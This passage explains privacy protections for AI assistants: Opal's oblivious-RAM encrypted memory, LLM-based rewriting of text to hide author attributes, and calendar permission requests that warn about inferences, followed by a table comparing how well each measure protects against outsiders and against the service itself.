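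Encryption alone would not be enough, because the company could still see which records the assistant fetched. An assistant retrieves records similar in meaning to the question, so Kaviani and colleagues consider the pattern of retrieval nearly as revealing as the question itself. If the assistant fetched the same encrypted records whenever Ruth asked about her workload, the company could learn that she kept returning to the same subject, and with other clues about what the records contained, it might also learn why.

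Opal hides its access pattern with oblivious RAM. The disk stores encrypted blocks in a tree, and every request reads and rewrites a fixed number of blocks, whichever record the assistant needs. The work per request grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks stored, so doubling the store from one million blocks to two million adds about one level to the tree.

A fixed number of reads makes it difficult to follow leads from one record to another. Opal solves this by keeping a small index of people, sources and dates inside the enclave. If a user asks what Dina wrote last Monday, the system uses the index to narrow the search before it reads anything from the disk. This made retrieval 13 percentage points more accurate than searching by meaning alone. Opal took 2.32 seconds to answer a question and 0.94 seconds to store a new record, while an earlier type of secure design would have needed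 about 6.8 and 8.5 seconds. The accuracy tests used made-up personal records, so results may differ on real archives.

Kaviani and colleagues also prove a limit on what an attacker can learn. In their proof, the attacker prepares two equally large sets of records, one for a stressed Ruth and one for a relaxed Ruth, and the system secretly loads one of them. The attacker controls everything outside the enclaves and chooses what requests to make, but cannot see the answers. Even with this control, the attacker can guess which set the system loaded only negligibly more often than half the time.

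The guarantee assumes that nobody can break into the enclaves, but researchers have found ways to extract some information from such hardware by measuring timing and other side effects. The company can also still see that Ruth is using the service and whether she is storing a record or asking a question. Most importantly, Opal protects the data the assistant reads but does not control what the assistant does next, so its requests to a hotel, for example, could still reveal a medical condition.

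### Rewriting text to hide attributes

Another approach is to change the text before anyone else reads it. Deleting only names, places and numbers leaves many indirect clues, as the earlier test on forum comments showed.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) describe a stronger method in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*. A language model first guesses the author's attributes and identifies the clues it used. A model then rewrites those passages, and the process repeats. For example, it might replace "hook turn" with "turn" so that a comment no longer points to Melbourne. In their tests, this method hid attributes better than commercial tools and kept the text more useful.

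The data processing inequality implies that if a rewritten message contains no information about its sender's mood, no future model can recover the mood from that message alone. But a test can show only that a particular model failed to recover it. A stronger model might detect a clue that the rewriting model left in, or combine the message with other records.

Rewriting a message to hide personal information works best when the reader doesn't need that information. A question about tax software can make sense without revealing where its author lives. If Ruth wants to tell Dina that she feels overwhelmed, removing every sign of stress would defeat the purpose of the message. Making all her work emails equally cheerful could also mislead Paul when she needs help.

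If Ruth pastes an email into a company's anonymisation service to have it rewritten, that company sees the original. To hide the email's clues from every service, she would have to run the software on her own device or in a trusted enclave, and delete or protect any other copies.

### Permission requests that mention inferences

Permission requests let people withhold records from an app before it can use them to infer anything. Radway and colleagues compared these requests on Android and Apple phones. Android's requests name the data an app would access but give no reason. Apple requires developers to supply one, which appears in the request. Both companies also publish developers' descriptions of how their apps handle data, but neither can verify what happens after the data reach a developer's servers.

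A reason such as "to help you schedule meetings" may be true but incomplete. Radway and colleagues propose that phones warn people, repeatedly and not just once, about what an app could infer from the data. A request for Ruth's calendar might read:

> If you allow access, this app can read your calendar. Calendar entries can reveal medical appointments, religious activities and who you spend time with. Apps may also use them to guess whether you are stressed, and such guesses are often wrong.

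A warning that exaggerates what software can detect could make people trust its guesses too much. A warning that listed every possible inference would be too long to read, and people might learn to dismiss frequent warnings. Priva-See's participants became less comfortable with sharing after they saw statements about themselves, but a general warning may not have the same effect. A phone could instead show a few examples of what can be inferred from the person's own calendar, generated on the device, though some people might find them disturbing.

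More limited permissions could reduce what people lose by refusing to share data. A scheduling app needs to know when Ruth is busy, but it often doesn't need the names of her appointments. If the phone shared only the times, the app could avoid clashes without learning that she had seen a psychiatrist.

### Outsiders and the service itself

The table compares protection from outsiders, such as hackers who break into a company's servers, with protection from the company that provides the service.

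| Measure | Protection from outsiders | Protection from the service | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption | Good while the keys are safe | None if the service can decrypt the data | Everything the service reads |
| Processing on the device | Good unless someone breaks into the device | Good if the app uploads neither records nor conclusions | Requests that the assistant sends to others |
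| Opal's encrypted memory | Good | Good if the enclaves are secure and run the promised software | When a person uses the service, and what the assistant does |
| Rewriting text | Partial | Partial, and only if it happens before the service sees the text | Facts the message must convey, and clues the rewriting missed |
| Clearer permission requests | None after the person shares the data | Good for data the person withholds | Everything the person allows |

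These measures give Ruth more control than they give Dina. If Ruth's phone analysed Dina's messages without uploading anything, the company would learn nothing about Dina's marriage, but Ruth's assistant could still draw conclusions about it without Dina's consent. Dina could run a rewriting tool before sending a message, but hiding her troubles from the assistant would also hide them from Ruth.
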